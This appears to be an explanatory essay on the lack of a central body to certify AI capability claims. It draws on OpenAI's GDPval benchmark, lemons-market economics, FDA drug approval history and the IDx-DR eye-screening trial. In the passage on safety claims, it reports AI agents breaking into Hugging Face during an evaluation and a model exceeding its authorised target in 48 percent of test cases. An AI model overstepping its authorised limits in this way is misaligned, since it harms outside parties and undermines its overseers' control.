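# The absence of a central certifying authority for claims about what AI can do

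## What it means to certify a claim

To certify a claim, in the broad sense, is to vouch that it meets a set standard of proof. Patients and pensioners depend on claims they cannot check, so in medicine and insurance a recognised body sets the standard and vouches for those who meet it. Customers, investors and governments similarly act on claims that artificial intelligence (AI) companies publish about what their systems can do, from examination scores to finished professional work. Much of the evidence for these claims comes from the companies' own tests.

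One example is *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 website announcement of its flagship model of the same name. In it, Niko Grupen of Harvey, a firm that sells AI tools to lawyers, reports that in early tests Astra approached legal work much as a sharp lawyer would, for instance by exposing unsupported assumptions and turning gaps in the file into concrete points for drafting.

A law firm could test this claim by trying Astra on its own files, but it would learn mainly about those files. A bar association's examinations are designed for human candidates. An examiner would have to define the task (contract review or litigation, and under which country's law) and find a comparison group of lawyers with a stated amount of experience. The judges should not know which work came from the machine, and the examiner should set the pass mark before the results come in. The examiner would also need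 the exact version of the model and of its harness, the software that manages the model's tools, memory and attempts during a test and can change its score. All the results should be available to the examiner, including the failures.

OpenAI has done part of what certification requires with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. *GDPval* (2025) draws its tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the American economy. An expert needs seven hours on average to complete one, and the longest take weeks. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT-5 stacks up to humans*, experienced professionals compared reports written by AI with reports by other professionals and chose the better one. Investment bankers, for instance, judged surveys of the competitors in last-mile delivery. The professionals rated GPT-5-high, a version of a model OpenAI has since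 replaced, as equal to or better than the human in 40.6 percent of comparisons.

Whether that figure means that the model worked as well as a professional depends on a threshold that no outside body had set. The score is also an average over 44 occupations, so a hospital cannot tell from it how well the model handles nursing tasks. Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, is uncertain too, because writing one good report is only part of an investment banker's job, and perhaps not the hardest part. OpenAI designed the test, recruited the judges and announced the result for its own model. None of this makes the number wrong, but it leaves readers with no one but OpenAI to ask about it.

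### Capability claims and safety claims

Grupen's remark and the GDPval score are both capability claims, statements about what an AI system can do. A safety claim is a statement that a system will not cause a given harm, or that a safeguard works. OpenAI also made a safety claim about Astra. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model will overstep its limits when it faces a hard or impossible task. Astra went beyond its authorised target in none of the cases, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards of the commercial product, did so in 48 percent.

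To interpret that zero, an outsider would want to know whether both models ran under the same conditions and how many runs there were. If 100 independent runs produce no breach, the true breach rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With 1,000 clean runs, that upper limit drops to about 0.3 percent.

Safety claims often rest on capability claims. The Next Web (2026) reported that Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in OpenAI's own safety framework, and that OpenAI restricted the version it deployed. This version refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits (working demonstrations of a security flaw), safety systems can halt work that looks like an attack, and business customers get access only after an administrator switches it on. How strong these safeguards need to be depends on what Astra can do. If the tests had missed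 much of its capability, the claim that the safeguards suffice could be false even if each of them worked as designed. When a developer argues that a model is safe because it lacks some dangerous skill, the safety argument is itself a capability claim. A test too weak to detect the skill will appear to support that claim even if the model has the skill.

### Four terms

People use the words for outside checking loosely, and four of them need to stay apart.

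| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | A formal statement by a recognised body that a product, person or organisation meets a set standard | An accountant passes an examination and may put "CPA" after her name |
| Licensing | Legal permission without which the law forbids an activity or sale | A driver needs a licence to take a car on the road |
| Accreditation | Recognition that a body is competent to certify or audit others | A national body confirms that a laboratory is fit to test drinking water |
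| Audit | An examination of claims or practices against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion | An accountant checks a company's books against accounting rules and signs a report |

Certification and licensing may begin with the same examination, but only licensing bars people who fail or never apply from doing the work. The economist Milton Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, illustrated the difference with accountants. In most American states at the time, accountants were subject only to certification, so anyone could do the work but using the title of certified public accountant required passing a test. But many states were also restricting a growing range of tasks to holders of the title, and for those tasks the certificate had become a licence. Such a task is called a reserved activity, meaning work that the law allows only qualified or registered people to do. The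 equivalent for products is pre-market approval, a rule that a product may not be sold until an authority has reviewed the evidence for it. Friedman placed registration below both certification and licensing, because it only requires people to enter their names on an official list.

Proposals for AI make the same distinction. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from NTIA, the American agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, treats voluntary certification as a way to help buyers navigate the market, and describes mandatory certification before release as a form of licensing. NTIA thought requiring certification for every AI system was impractical because AI may end up in almost every product.

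An audit commits the auditor to less than a certificate does. The auditor reaches a conclusion, which may be that the company fell short, and can use criteria that someone else wrote. The auditor may be a third party, meaning neither the maker of the claim nor the maker's customer, though people dispute how independent a third party must be. Under an auditee-pays arrangement, the examined company chooses and pays its examiner, who then has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings.

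### What a body certifies, and with what powers

Certificates attach to four kinds of object: a product, a person, a signed opinion or an organisation. Each tells the public something different.

A product certificate covers the version the examiner tested, and it loses value when the maker alters the product. A certificate for a person covers their training and knowledge at one date. Kenneth Arrow (1963), in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, reported a colleague's observation that medical licences guarantee a physician's training but not continued good performance as medicine changes. A signed opinion covers a single statement by a qualified person, such as a physician's certification that a patient is ill. Arrow noted that society expects physicians to put correct information ahead of pleasing the customer. A certificate for an organisation, such as a hospital, covers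 how it works but does not establish whether any single result is good.

An authority could in principle handle Grupen's claim about legal work in any of these ways. It might certify that this version of Astra reviews contracts to a stated standard. It might instead license the engineers who run the tests, or require a named expert to sign the claim and take responsibility for it. Or it might certify that OpenAI has sound testing procedures, without endorsing any one score.

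A certifier may hold up to three powers: to set the standard, to see the evidence, and to withhold permission. Different bodies often hold these powers. A consumer magazine chooses its own standards and tests the goods it buys, but it cannot stop a sale. A financial auditor sees the books and applies rules that others wrote. In Friedman's account of American medicine, a council of the American Medical Association decided which medical schools were good enough, and states refused to license graduates of any other school. For new medicines in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration holds all three.

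The second power, access to evidence, comes in degrees. An examiner may get a summary, the complete records, or enough access to run its own tests, and only its own tests can reveal something the company never looked for. An examiner that sees evidence but has no fixed standard produces reports that are hard to compare. One that has both but cannot withhold permission depends on customers, investors or courts to act on what it publishes.

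### Why buyers want a certifier

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. A buyer who cannot tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon") will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of the best cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, buyers offer less, and owners of the next-best cars stop selling too.

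In Akerlof's example, put into dollars, cars are worth anything from $0 to $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common. Each car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer, so every sale could leave both sides better off. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell, so the cars on offer are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to a buyer. Nobody who knows this will pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the average value to owners drops to $375, and a buyer would pay only $562.50. At any price *p*, the cars on offer are worth an average of *p*/2 to their owners, and buyers will pay 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*. That is always less than *p*, so no car sells. If buyers could see quality, every car could be sold, with an average gain of $500 per car.

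The total collapse results from the chosen numbers; if buyers valued the cars at more than twice what the owners did, trade would survive. Akerlof chose cars because they are easy to understand and did not claim the example was realistic. The mechanism applies more generally, though. Sellers who misdescribe bad goods harm the customers they cheat and, less obviously, drive out honest sellers who cannot prove their honesty. Akerlof listed institutions that counteract this: guarantees, which shift the risk to the seller; brand names, which give disappointed customers a way to retaliate; and licences and certificates.

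Akerlof's model of the used-car market only partly fits AI. A buyer can try an AI model many times at low cost before relying on it, which is harder with a car. The seller also doesn't know everything about the product. OpenAI, for example, based its test of overstepping on lessons from the Hugging Face incident, after the behaviour had done damage. A certifier of AI claims would therefore have to produce new evidence, whereas Akerlof's buyers only needed to learn what the sellers already knew.

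Trials help a buyer who can recognise a good result, and Arrow's work on medical care deals with the buyer who cannot. A patient buys largely information from a physician, and a buyer who knew enough to measure the value of that information would already have it. A client who asks an AI model for a legal memorandum is in much the same position. Severe illness also gives the patient few chances to learn by repetition. For Arrow, the ignorance that matters is that patients do not know the consequences of what they buy. Most people do not know how a car is made, but this does them little harm because they know what the car will do for them.

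Arrow argued that because patients cannot inspect the service, they rely on trust in the physician, and society backs that trust with strict requirements for entering the profession. He saw three possible responses to the demand for guaranteed quality: license the occupation, certify it without excluding anyone, or do nothing. The choice should depend on how hard it is for consumers to choose unaided and on what happens when they choose badly. By that test, different uses of one AI model could call for different treatment, since an error in a drug dose does more harm than an error in a party invitation.

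### The case against licences

Arrow acknowledged that licensing restricts supply, raises prices, and ties up costly physicians in tasks that people with less training could do. Friedman thought these costs were decisive. He argued that the pressure on legislatures to license a trade comes from the trade itself. Barbers care intensely about the rules of barbering, while their customers think about it for a few minutes a month, so only the barbers organise. The trade usually ends up running the licensing board as well, and Friedman cited a finding by the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn that 75 percent of such boards consisted only of licensed practitioners. As an example of how a profession could use this control, he described how the medical association's council wrote to medical schools during the depression of the 1930s that they were admitting more students than they could properly train.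 Within a year or two, every school had cut its intake.

A year later, Arrow doubted that monopoly explained the entry rules. He agreed that existing physicians gain from the rules, but argued that the public pressure needed to enact them must have deeper causes. The two positions are partly compatible, because patients may want a guarantee and the profession may still set its terms to suit itself.

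Friedman's alternative was certification, which informs the public but leaves everyone free to hire the uncertified. That freedom limits how far the certified can raise their prices. He expected private bodies to supply most certification, but buyers can pass the information on to others free of charge, so certifiers may earn too little to do enough of it. He also allowed one serious argument for licensing, which is that incompetent work can harm people outside the transaction, as when a physician sets off an epidemic. Applied to AI, this argument roughly separates safety claims from capability claims. A poor legal memorandum hurts the client who chose to rely on it, so a certificate might be enough protection. But when a model helps an intruder break into a stranger's computers, the harm falls on someone who did not choose to rely on the model.

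In research described by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018), the finance scholar Jonathan Berk and his co-author found that consumers can lose even when an agency only informs them about the quality of practitioners, as certification does. Prices in a market with charlatans are already lower to reflect the risk, and forcing the charlatans out reduces competition and raises prices. This argument assumes that prices adjust to the danger, but the price of an AI service need not reflect harm to people who never bought it.

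In *Quacks, lemons and licensing* (1979), Hayne Leland examined when a minimum standard does more good than harm in a market like Akerlof's. He found that a standard is generally not the ideal remedy but raises welfare in some cases. Akerlof's cars show how, although Leland's own model is more general. Suppose an inspector bars every car worth less than $667 to its owner. The remaining cars are worth $1,333 on average to their owners and $2,000 to buyers, so every remaining owner is willing to sell at $2,000. Two-thirds of all cars now trade, where none did before. If the inspector instead bars every car worth less than $1,500, only a quarter of the cars can trade, and the total gain falls by about half. The owners of the best cars still prefer the stricter rule, because buyers would then pay up to $2,625. Leland similarly concluded that a profession that sets its own standard is likely to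 set it too high.

The blog Healthcare Economist, in a summary of Leland's model, lists three conditions under which a minimum standard helps most: buyers care a lot about differences in quality, demand falls little when the price rises, and better quality costs little to provide. Medicine probably meets the first two conditions but not the third. Michael Metzger reworked the analysis in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission and agreed that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable. He concluded that a lemons problem alone does not justify occupational licensing.

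The dispute over whether licensing protects incumbents already extends to AI. In comments to NTIA, OpenAI supported licensing requirements for future generations of the most capable models, while Engine, which represents start-ups, warned that mandatory licensing would build a "regulatory moat" around large companies. Friedman would have expected an established firm to favour licensing. That does not refute the case for licensing, but it makes who writes the standard as important as whether to have one.

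In late 2026, many public and private bodies test AI models, including frontier models, which are the general-purpose models at or near the best performance of their time. None of these bodies holds all three powers over capability claims in general.

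## The Food and Drug Administration: approving drugs and medical AI

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds all three powers over medicines sold in the United States. It also authorises medical devices, including some AI systems, so it has already ruled on claims about what particular AI systems can do.

### From a maker's claim to a permitted one

A company that wants to sell a new drug must first name the condition it is for and the patients who have it, which the FDA calls the drug's indication. "Lowers blood pressure in adults with hypertension" is specific enough to test, while "supports the heart" is too vague. Trials on people then usually run in three phases. In the first, researchers look for a tolerable dose in a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers. In the second, they give the drug to up to a few hundred patients and watch for side effects and early signs of benefit.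 In the third, they compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients.

Since 1962 American law has required "substantial evidence" that a drug works. The evidence must come from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, and be good enough for such experts to conclude fairly that the drug has the effect claimed on its label. If 70 of 100 people with a cold feel better after a week on a new pill, the pill may have done nothing, because most colds clear up anyway. Researchers therefore need a control group of similar patients who take a dummy pill, and ideally neither the patients nor their doctors know who took which.

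The company and FDA staff also agree on end points, the outcomes that will decide whether the drug worked. Some end points are surrogates, measurements that stand in for a slower outcome, according to the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that has studied the FDA as a possible model for AI policy. A shrinking tumour, for instance, may stand in for remission. Choosing the end point beforehand makes it less likely that a drug will appear to work by chance. A company that measured 20 unrelated outcomes of a worthless drug would have a 64 percent chance of at least one statistically significant result at the usual 5 percent level.

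The finished application includes at least one efficacy trial for each indication, and the FDA's medical and statistical officers write their own reviews of those trials. *Reporting Bias in Drug Trials Submitted to the Food and Drug Administration* used these reviews as a master list of trials, which journals alone don't provide, to check which trials had been published.

If the FDA judges that the benefits outweigh the risks, it approves the drug for the named use. The label states that use, the dose and the known dangers, and the company may promote the drug only for what is on the label. Physicians may still prescribe it for other conditions, so the rule restricts what the company can claim more than how physicians practice. The company carries the burden of proof throughout, so the FDA can refuse a drug without showing that it is useless.

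### How the FDA got its powers

The first federal drug laws dealt with false labels. *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development* traces them to 1906, when Congress banned interstate sales of drugs whose labels misstated their ingredients or purity. In 1912 Congress also banned false therapeutic claims on labels. Officials could act against a bad product only once it was on sale.

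In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antimicrobial drug, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed 105 people. Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required makers to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked, before they sold it. If a maker exaggerated a drug's benefits, the FDA had to bring a case after the drug was on sale.

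The requirement to prove that drugs work dates from 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had introduced a bill to lower drug prices and tighten control of the industry, but it lacked support in the Senate, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drugs for rare diseases. Then news broke that thalidomide, a sleeping pill, had caused birth defects in thousands of babies in western Europe. Reports that an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had helped keep the drug off the American market aroused public support for stronger rules, according to *Food and drug administration's critical path initiative and innovations in drug development*. That October, Congress passed a revised bill that dropped most of the price provisions and required makers to prove efficacy as well as safety.

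Thalidomide is an odd argument for requiring proof of effectiveness, because the problem with the drug was safety, and the FDA already had the power to stop dangerous drugs. The legal scholar Matthew Herder (2023) points out in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* that the agency had also begun asking makers for proof of effectiveness several years earlier. The scandal persuaded enough legislators to vote to make that practice a firm legal duty.

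### Checking the old claims

The new law left the FDA with a backlog of drugs that it had approved between 1938 and 1962 for safety alone. The agency hired the National Academy of Sciences and its research council to make a first evaluation of more than 3,400 of them, according to FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*. It then reviewed the council's reports and published its own findings, which also applied to a larger number of similar products that companies had marketed without separate approval.

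The agency later gave a congressional committee the results, which FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* reproduces. By 1984 the FDA had found about 2,225 of the roughly 3,400 products effective for at least one use. The remaining 1,175 or so, about 35 percent, had not passed, though a few of those cases were still undecided. The products had more than 16,000 claimed uses, nearly five each. Because a product needed only one effective use to pass, the share of individual claims that failed was probably higher than 35 percent.

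Some of the failed drugs may have worked. They failed because they lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness, which nobody had asked their makers to collect. Even so, the results are a rare measurement of how reliable sellers' claims are when no one has to prove them. The makers were established companies, their drugs had passed a safety review, and physicians had been prescribing them for years. Neither the safety review nor that experience had removed the drugs that could not meet the effectiveness standard.

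Removing a product took far longer than assessing it. A maker that disagrees with the FDA's finding can ask for a hearing, and the product may stay on sale while the case is open. The agency issued its final decision on one group of hormone tablets in May 2026, more than 63 years after the law changed. A few proceedings remain open, including one on amphetamines.

A favourable finding can also be wrong. Asimov Press's *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs* describes how an expert panel reviewed 14 studies of oral phenylephrine, a decongestant in many cold remedies. The manufacturer had funded most of the studies, and only a few showed any benefit, yet the panel judged the drug safe and effective. The drug stayed on the market for another 50 years before the FDA announced in November 2024 that it planned to revoke the approval.

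### Useful drugs delayed, doubtful drugs approved

An authority that can refuse permission can err by approving a bad drug or by holding back a good one. Patients who die waiting for a good drug are much harder to identify than those hurt by a bad one, who can often be counted, as the victims of Elixir Sulfanilamide were. Critics argue that this makes the FDA too cautious.

*Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), from the critics' website FDAReview.org, cites a 1983 survey of the literature by the economists Grabowski and Vernon. Fewer new drugs were reaching the market, and Grabowski and Vernon concluded that the evidence did not generally support the view that the missing drugs were mostly worthless. The critics add that approval costs much the same however many patients a drug has. If it cost $100 million, that would be $10 per patient for a disease with 10 million patients,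 but $10,000 per patient for a disease with 10,000. Companies will therefore drop drugs for rare diseases first. The American Medical Association estimated in 1995 that as many as 10 percent of Americans have a rare disease.

The results of the Drug Efficacy Study partly answer this complaint by showing that there were ineffective drugs for the efficacy rule to catch, but they cannot show how many good drugs companies never developed. Congress and the FDA responded to the complaint by creating faster routes to approval. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, found that more than half of the approved products had used at least one special designation or expedited pathway, most notably the one for rare diseases. Since 1992, more than one in ten new approvals had come through accelerated approval, in which a surrogate measure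 substitutes for proof that patients benefit.

Accelerated approval is for serious or life-threatening conditions. The surrogate must be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and the company generally promises to confirm the benefit in a later trial. In June 2021 the FDA used this route for aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. The surrogate was a reduction in amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The dispute was over whether removing amyloid slows memory loss, and Herder judged that there was no clinical evidence that the drug treated the disease effectively. The drug initially cost $56,000 a year. The FDA defended its decision and gave the maker, Biogen, until 2030 to complete the confirmatory trial. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024, before the trial had produced results.

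The FDA can withdraw an accelerated approval if the later trial fails, but it has seldom done so against a company's wishes. In 2008 it approved bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer, then concluded that the follow-up study did not confirm the benefit. Patients and the maker, Genentech, disagreed. After a bitter public hearing, the commissioner ordered the withdrawal in a 69-page decision. One official later described the episode to Herder as "Armageddon". In the pathway's first 25 years, only five of 93 approvals for cancers and blood diseases ended in withdrawal. Another 16 withdrawals came in the two years before Herder wrote, when accelerated approvals were under greater scrutiny.

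Gemtuzumab, a leukaemia drug, complicates the case for quick withdrawals. The FDA approved it in 2000, but the confirmatory trial did not start until 2004. The maker withdrew the drug in 2010 after the trial showed no benefit and some patients died from its toxicity. New trials then found that a different dosing regimen helped patients live longer, and the FDA approved a lower-dose version in 2017. The first approval had exposed patients to a harmful dose for years, but a permanent ban would have denied later patients a useful drug.

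Herder attributes much of the trouble to how the FDA works. Drug companies pay it fees for reviews, and the law that sets up the fees also sets deadlines, so staff move on to the next application before they have settled the design of the follow-up trial. Unlike in an ordinary auditee-pays arrangement, the company cannot switch to a more lenient examiner, but the fees still influence what the examiner does first. Herder proposes pausing the review deadline until the FDA and the company agree on the follow-up trial or, more radically, letting an independent body design the trials and decide which drugs should stay on the market.

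### An AI claim that passed: IDx-DR

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. More than 24,000 Americans a year lose their sight to it, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), yet fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. IDx, a company that Michael Abràmoff founded in Iowa, built IDx-DR, an AI system that screens for the condition in ordinary doctors' offices.

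A member of the office staff takes two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks whether the pictures are good enough, and another looks for specific signs of disease, such as small haemorrhages, and combines them into a single result. According to the American College of Physicians notice *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018), the result is either more than mild retinopathy, with a referral to an eye specialist, or negative, with another screening in 12 months. No physician has to interpret the images, so the company was claiming that the software could detect the disease by itself.

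To test IDx-DR, the researchers enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at 10 primary care practices between January and July 2017. The staff who operated the system had never photographed eyes and received four hours of training. A certified photographer then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes and scanned the retina for swelling. These images went to the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which had long graded images for major trials. Three of its readers, who did not know the system's results, scored each set of photographs on an established severity scale, and the majority decided the score.

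IDx paid for the trial, so readers have the same reason to be suspicious as when OpenAI tests its own models. But IDx could not adjust the system or see the scores during the trial, because an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the images and results in escrow until the end. Another contractor managed the data and monitored the sites, and the FDA advised the researchers on the end points and statistics.

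The measures were sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears. The trial report gives thresholds of 85 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity, both discussed with the FDA beforehand. The formal statistical test was more lenient, requiring only that the data rule out a sensitivity below 75 percent and a specificity below 77.5 percent.

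IDx-DR and the reading centre both produced a result for 819 participants. IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy, or 87.4 percent, and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not, or 89.5 percent. Partway through the trial, the investigators had begun to seek out patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases. The main analysis, which adjusted the specificity figure for this, gave a sensitivity of 87.2 percent and a specificity of 90.7 percent, both above the published thresholds. However, the 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, which comfortably excludes 75 percent but not a true value somewhat below 85.

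Missing results could also have made the system look more accurate than it was. Forty participants lacked a complete grading from the reading centre. If all of those gradings had contradicted IDx-DR's results, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 percent. Another 33 people had photographs the system could not use, and 10 of those people had the disease.

An almost identical version of the system had earlier reached a sensitivity of 97 percent on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues offer several reasons why sensitivity was about ten points lower in the trial. In the laboratory, the human experts graded the same images as the software, while in the trial they had wider and better ones. The trial also used novices to take the system's photographs, and its patients were more like those a clinic would see. A buyer who had only the laboratory score would have expected the system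 to miss 3 percent of cases, but it missed about 13 percent in the trial.

Even 87 percent is higher than the average sensitivities of 33, 34 and 73 percent that eye specialists achieved on the same severity scale in three earlier studies, where they examined patients directly. Those studies involved different patients, so the comparison is indirect.

The FDA authorised the system on 11 April 2018, three months after the company applied. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, which reproduces the agency's decision summary, gives the terms. Health care providers may use the system to detect more than mild diabetic retinopathy in adults who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. They must use the Topcon NW400 camera, and the system is available only by prescription. The label carries a warning that IDx-DR does not look for glaucoma or any other disease. In the trial, 11 of the 819 participants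 had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR gave six of them a negative result.

### What a positive result means

Sensitivity and specificity describe how the system treats people whose condition is already known. A patient who has just received a positive result wants to know the reverse, the chance that they have the disease, and that depends on its prevalence, meaning how common it is among the people tested:

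chance of disease after a positive result = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have more than mild retinopathy. At a sensitivity of 87.2 percent, the system flags 87 of them and misses 13. At a specificity of 90.7 percent, it also flags 84 of the 900 patients without the disease. Of the 171 positive results, 87 are correct, so a patient with a positive result has a 51 percent chance of having the disease.

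| Patients with the disease, per 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Missed | False alarms | Chance that a positive result is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44 | 6 | 88 | 33% |
| 100 | 87 | 13 | 84 | 51% |
| 200 | 174 | 26 | 74 | 70% |

In the trial, 173 of 238 positive results (72.7 percent) and 556 of 581 negative results (95.7 percent) were correct. But 24 percent of the analysed participants had the disease, partly because the trial sought out patients with high blood sugar. Of the 500 recruited without that search, 97 (19 percent) had it. A clinic where fewer patients have the disease would see more false alarms for every true case. The table assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same across clinics, but they may differ where the typical case is milder.

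A test whose positive results are correct only half the time can still be useful, depending on what a positive result leads to. Here it leads to an examination by an eye specialist, whom people with diabetes should see every year anyway. The FDA worried more about missed cases, but reasoned that the disease progresses slowly and that the next screening could catch them. The same error rates would be unacceptable if a positive result led straight to surgery.

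### Entry by equivalence

IDx-DR was the first device of its kind, so the FDA had no rules for it. The agency created a category, retinal diagnostic software, and set conditions that made IDx-DR's evidence a model for later applicants. Makers must submit clinical data on sensitivity, specificity and the meaning of positive and negative results, with confidence intervals. They must train users and test that the training works. They also need a protocol that identifies which changes to the device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness.

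Most AI devices take another route, known as 510(k) after a section of the law. The maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 1,195 of the 1,247 entries (96 percent) in an earlier edition of the agency's list of AI devices had taken this route.

The evidence behind a finding of equivalence varies widely, even among eye-screening systems. AEYE-DS, a rival to IDx-DR, gained clearance in 2022 with its own trial of 531 people. Innolitics lists preset thresholds of 82 percent for sensitivity and 87 percent for specificity, and results of 93 and 91 percent. A 2021 version of IDx-DR needed no new clinical data because its maker relied on software and usability tests and referred the agency to the 2018 trial. For version 2.3, the company compared results with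 those of version 2.0. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* reports that sensitivity rose from 87.4 to 87.7 percent and specificity from 89.5 to 90.1 percent, while the share of patients who received a usable result fell from 96.4 to 95.2 percent.

Equivalence is a sensible test for an update like that one. It shows that the new product performs about as well as the old one for the same purpose, without requiring the maker to run a new trial of 900 people for each change. But the test can be no better than the evidence for the older device, and after a long series of small changes, the latest product may have little in common with the one tested on patients.

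Clearance also does not prove that patients end up healthier. Tobey, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare*, quote a summit report in the Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA) to that effect. They also describe a study of roughly 1,000 cleared AI devices by researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale. Most of the recalled devices from publicly traded companies had not undergone clinical testing, and many recalls came within a year of clearance. Even the IDx-DR trial measured agreement with expert graders and did not follow patients to see whether fewer of them lost their sight.

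### Generative AI and the 2026 proposals

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries when the agency updated it on 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, up from 1,451 authorisations by the end of 2025. The agency compiles it by searching public summaries for AI-related terms and warns that it is not comprehensive. According to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026), none of the devices uses generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images.

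People still ask chatbots about their health. FDA review depends on what a product is intended to do, and Tobey and colleagues report that some companies probably avoid review by describing their chatbots as wellness aids and therefore not medical devices. A seller can thus avoid certification by claiming less, even if customers use the product in the same way.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It contains 26 questions (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*), and the agency took comments until 19 October. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not indicate what evidence the agency will expect.

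The paper suggests rating a device's risk on two scales: how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. An app that explains a blood test would rate low on both, and one that tells a patient to change an insulin dose would rate high. A maker could not lower the rating by adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction. For evidence, the paper proposes a two-part competency assessment, which AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* summarises as benchmark tests followed by clinical confirmation.

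There are good reasons for the second part. In a September 2025 Microsoft Research study cited by Tobey and colleagues, leading models often answered medical benchmark questions correctly after the researchers removed the images the questions were about. Such a score shows skill at guessing the expected answer. The drop in IDx-DR's sensitivity between laboratory and clinic is a milder case of the same problem.

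The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and AI developers, objected to the word "competency". It asked the FDA to evaluate specific tasks, such as gathering a patient's history or recognising when to call for help, and to avoid implying that a system has general competence. The Chamber wants predictable rules for its members, but its objection is also reasonable. When a physician passes an examination, the result is evidence of wider ability, and it is uncertain whether the same is true for a language model.

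The paper also considers files on foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other companies build products on. A developer such as OpenAI could submit technical information about its model to the FDA once, and device makers could refer to it. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) stresses that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to prove safety and effectiveness.

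Congress may change the agency's powers in the meantime. Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician who chairs the Senate's health committee, has released a draft of the PATIENT AI Act and is taking comments until 1 December 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft would divide AI health products between the FDA and the federal office for health information technology, so that riskier tools face strict review and simpler ones reach users more easily. It would also let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis and create a way for the government to pay for AI tools. Rolling review would bring improvements to patients sooner, but how much it protects them would depend on whether each new version must repeat the tests the old one passed.

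### Why the eye-screening claim could pass

IDx-DR checked for one disease in a defined group of patients, using one camera, and its only possible outputs were two results or a request for better images. The researchers could therefore work out how many patients they needed and what would count as an error. A general-purpose model has no fixed set of uses. For that reason, the AI Now Institute doubts that FDA-style review suits these models, and thinks it works better for a particular application built on one. Proposals for government approval of AI models before release face the same difficulty.

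The system was also fixed, in that the FDA authorised the same software the contractor had locked before the trial. The protocol for changes specified when the company had to return to the FDA. The makers could still improve the software, as version 2.3 shows, and compare the new result with the old one. A company that alters a model every few weeks, or changes the harness around it, would need a similar protocol for a certificate to remain meaningful.

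Finally, the field had agreed on what a right answer was. The severity scale was older than IDx-DR, and the people who applied it did not work for the company. The standard was imperfect. Retinal scans found swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 participants, but the graders had seen it in the photographs of only six. Specialists still accepted the scale and its readers as the best available, so the result did not depend on IDx's opinion of its product. To certify that a model works like a sharp lawyer, an examiner would need a similar reading centre for legal work, with readers who agree closely enough on what good work looks like to grade it without knowing who or what wrote it.

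## The Royal College of Physicians and the medical register: licensing people

The FDA certifies products. Medicine also certifies people, and in Britain two bodies share that work. The Royal College of Physicians, the older of the two, trains and examines physicians. It cannot stop anyone from practising, although people often assume that it decides who may practise medicine. That power lies with the General Medical Council (GMC), which keeps the register of doctors, and with the tribunals that can remove a doctor from it.

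### Nineteen examiners and one register

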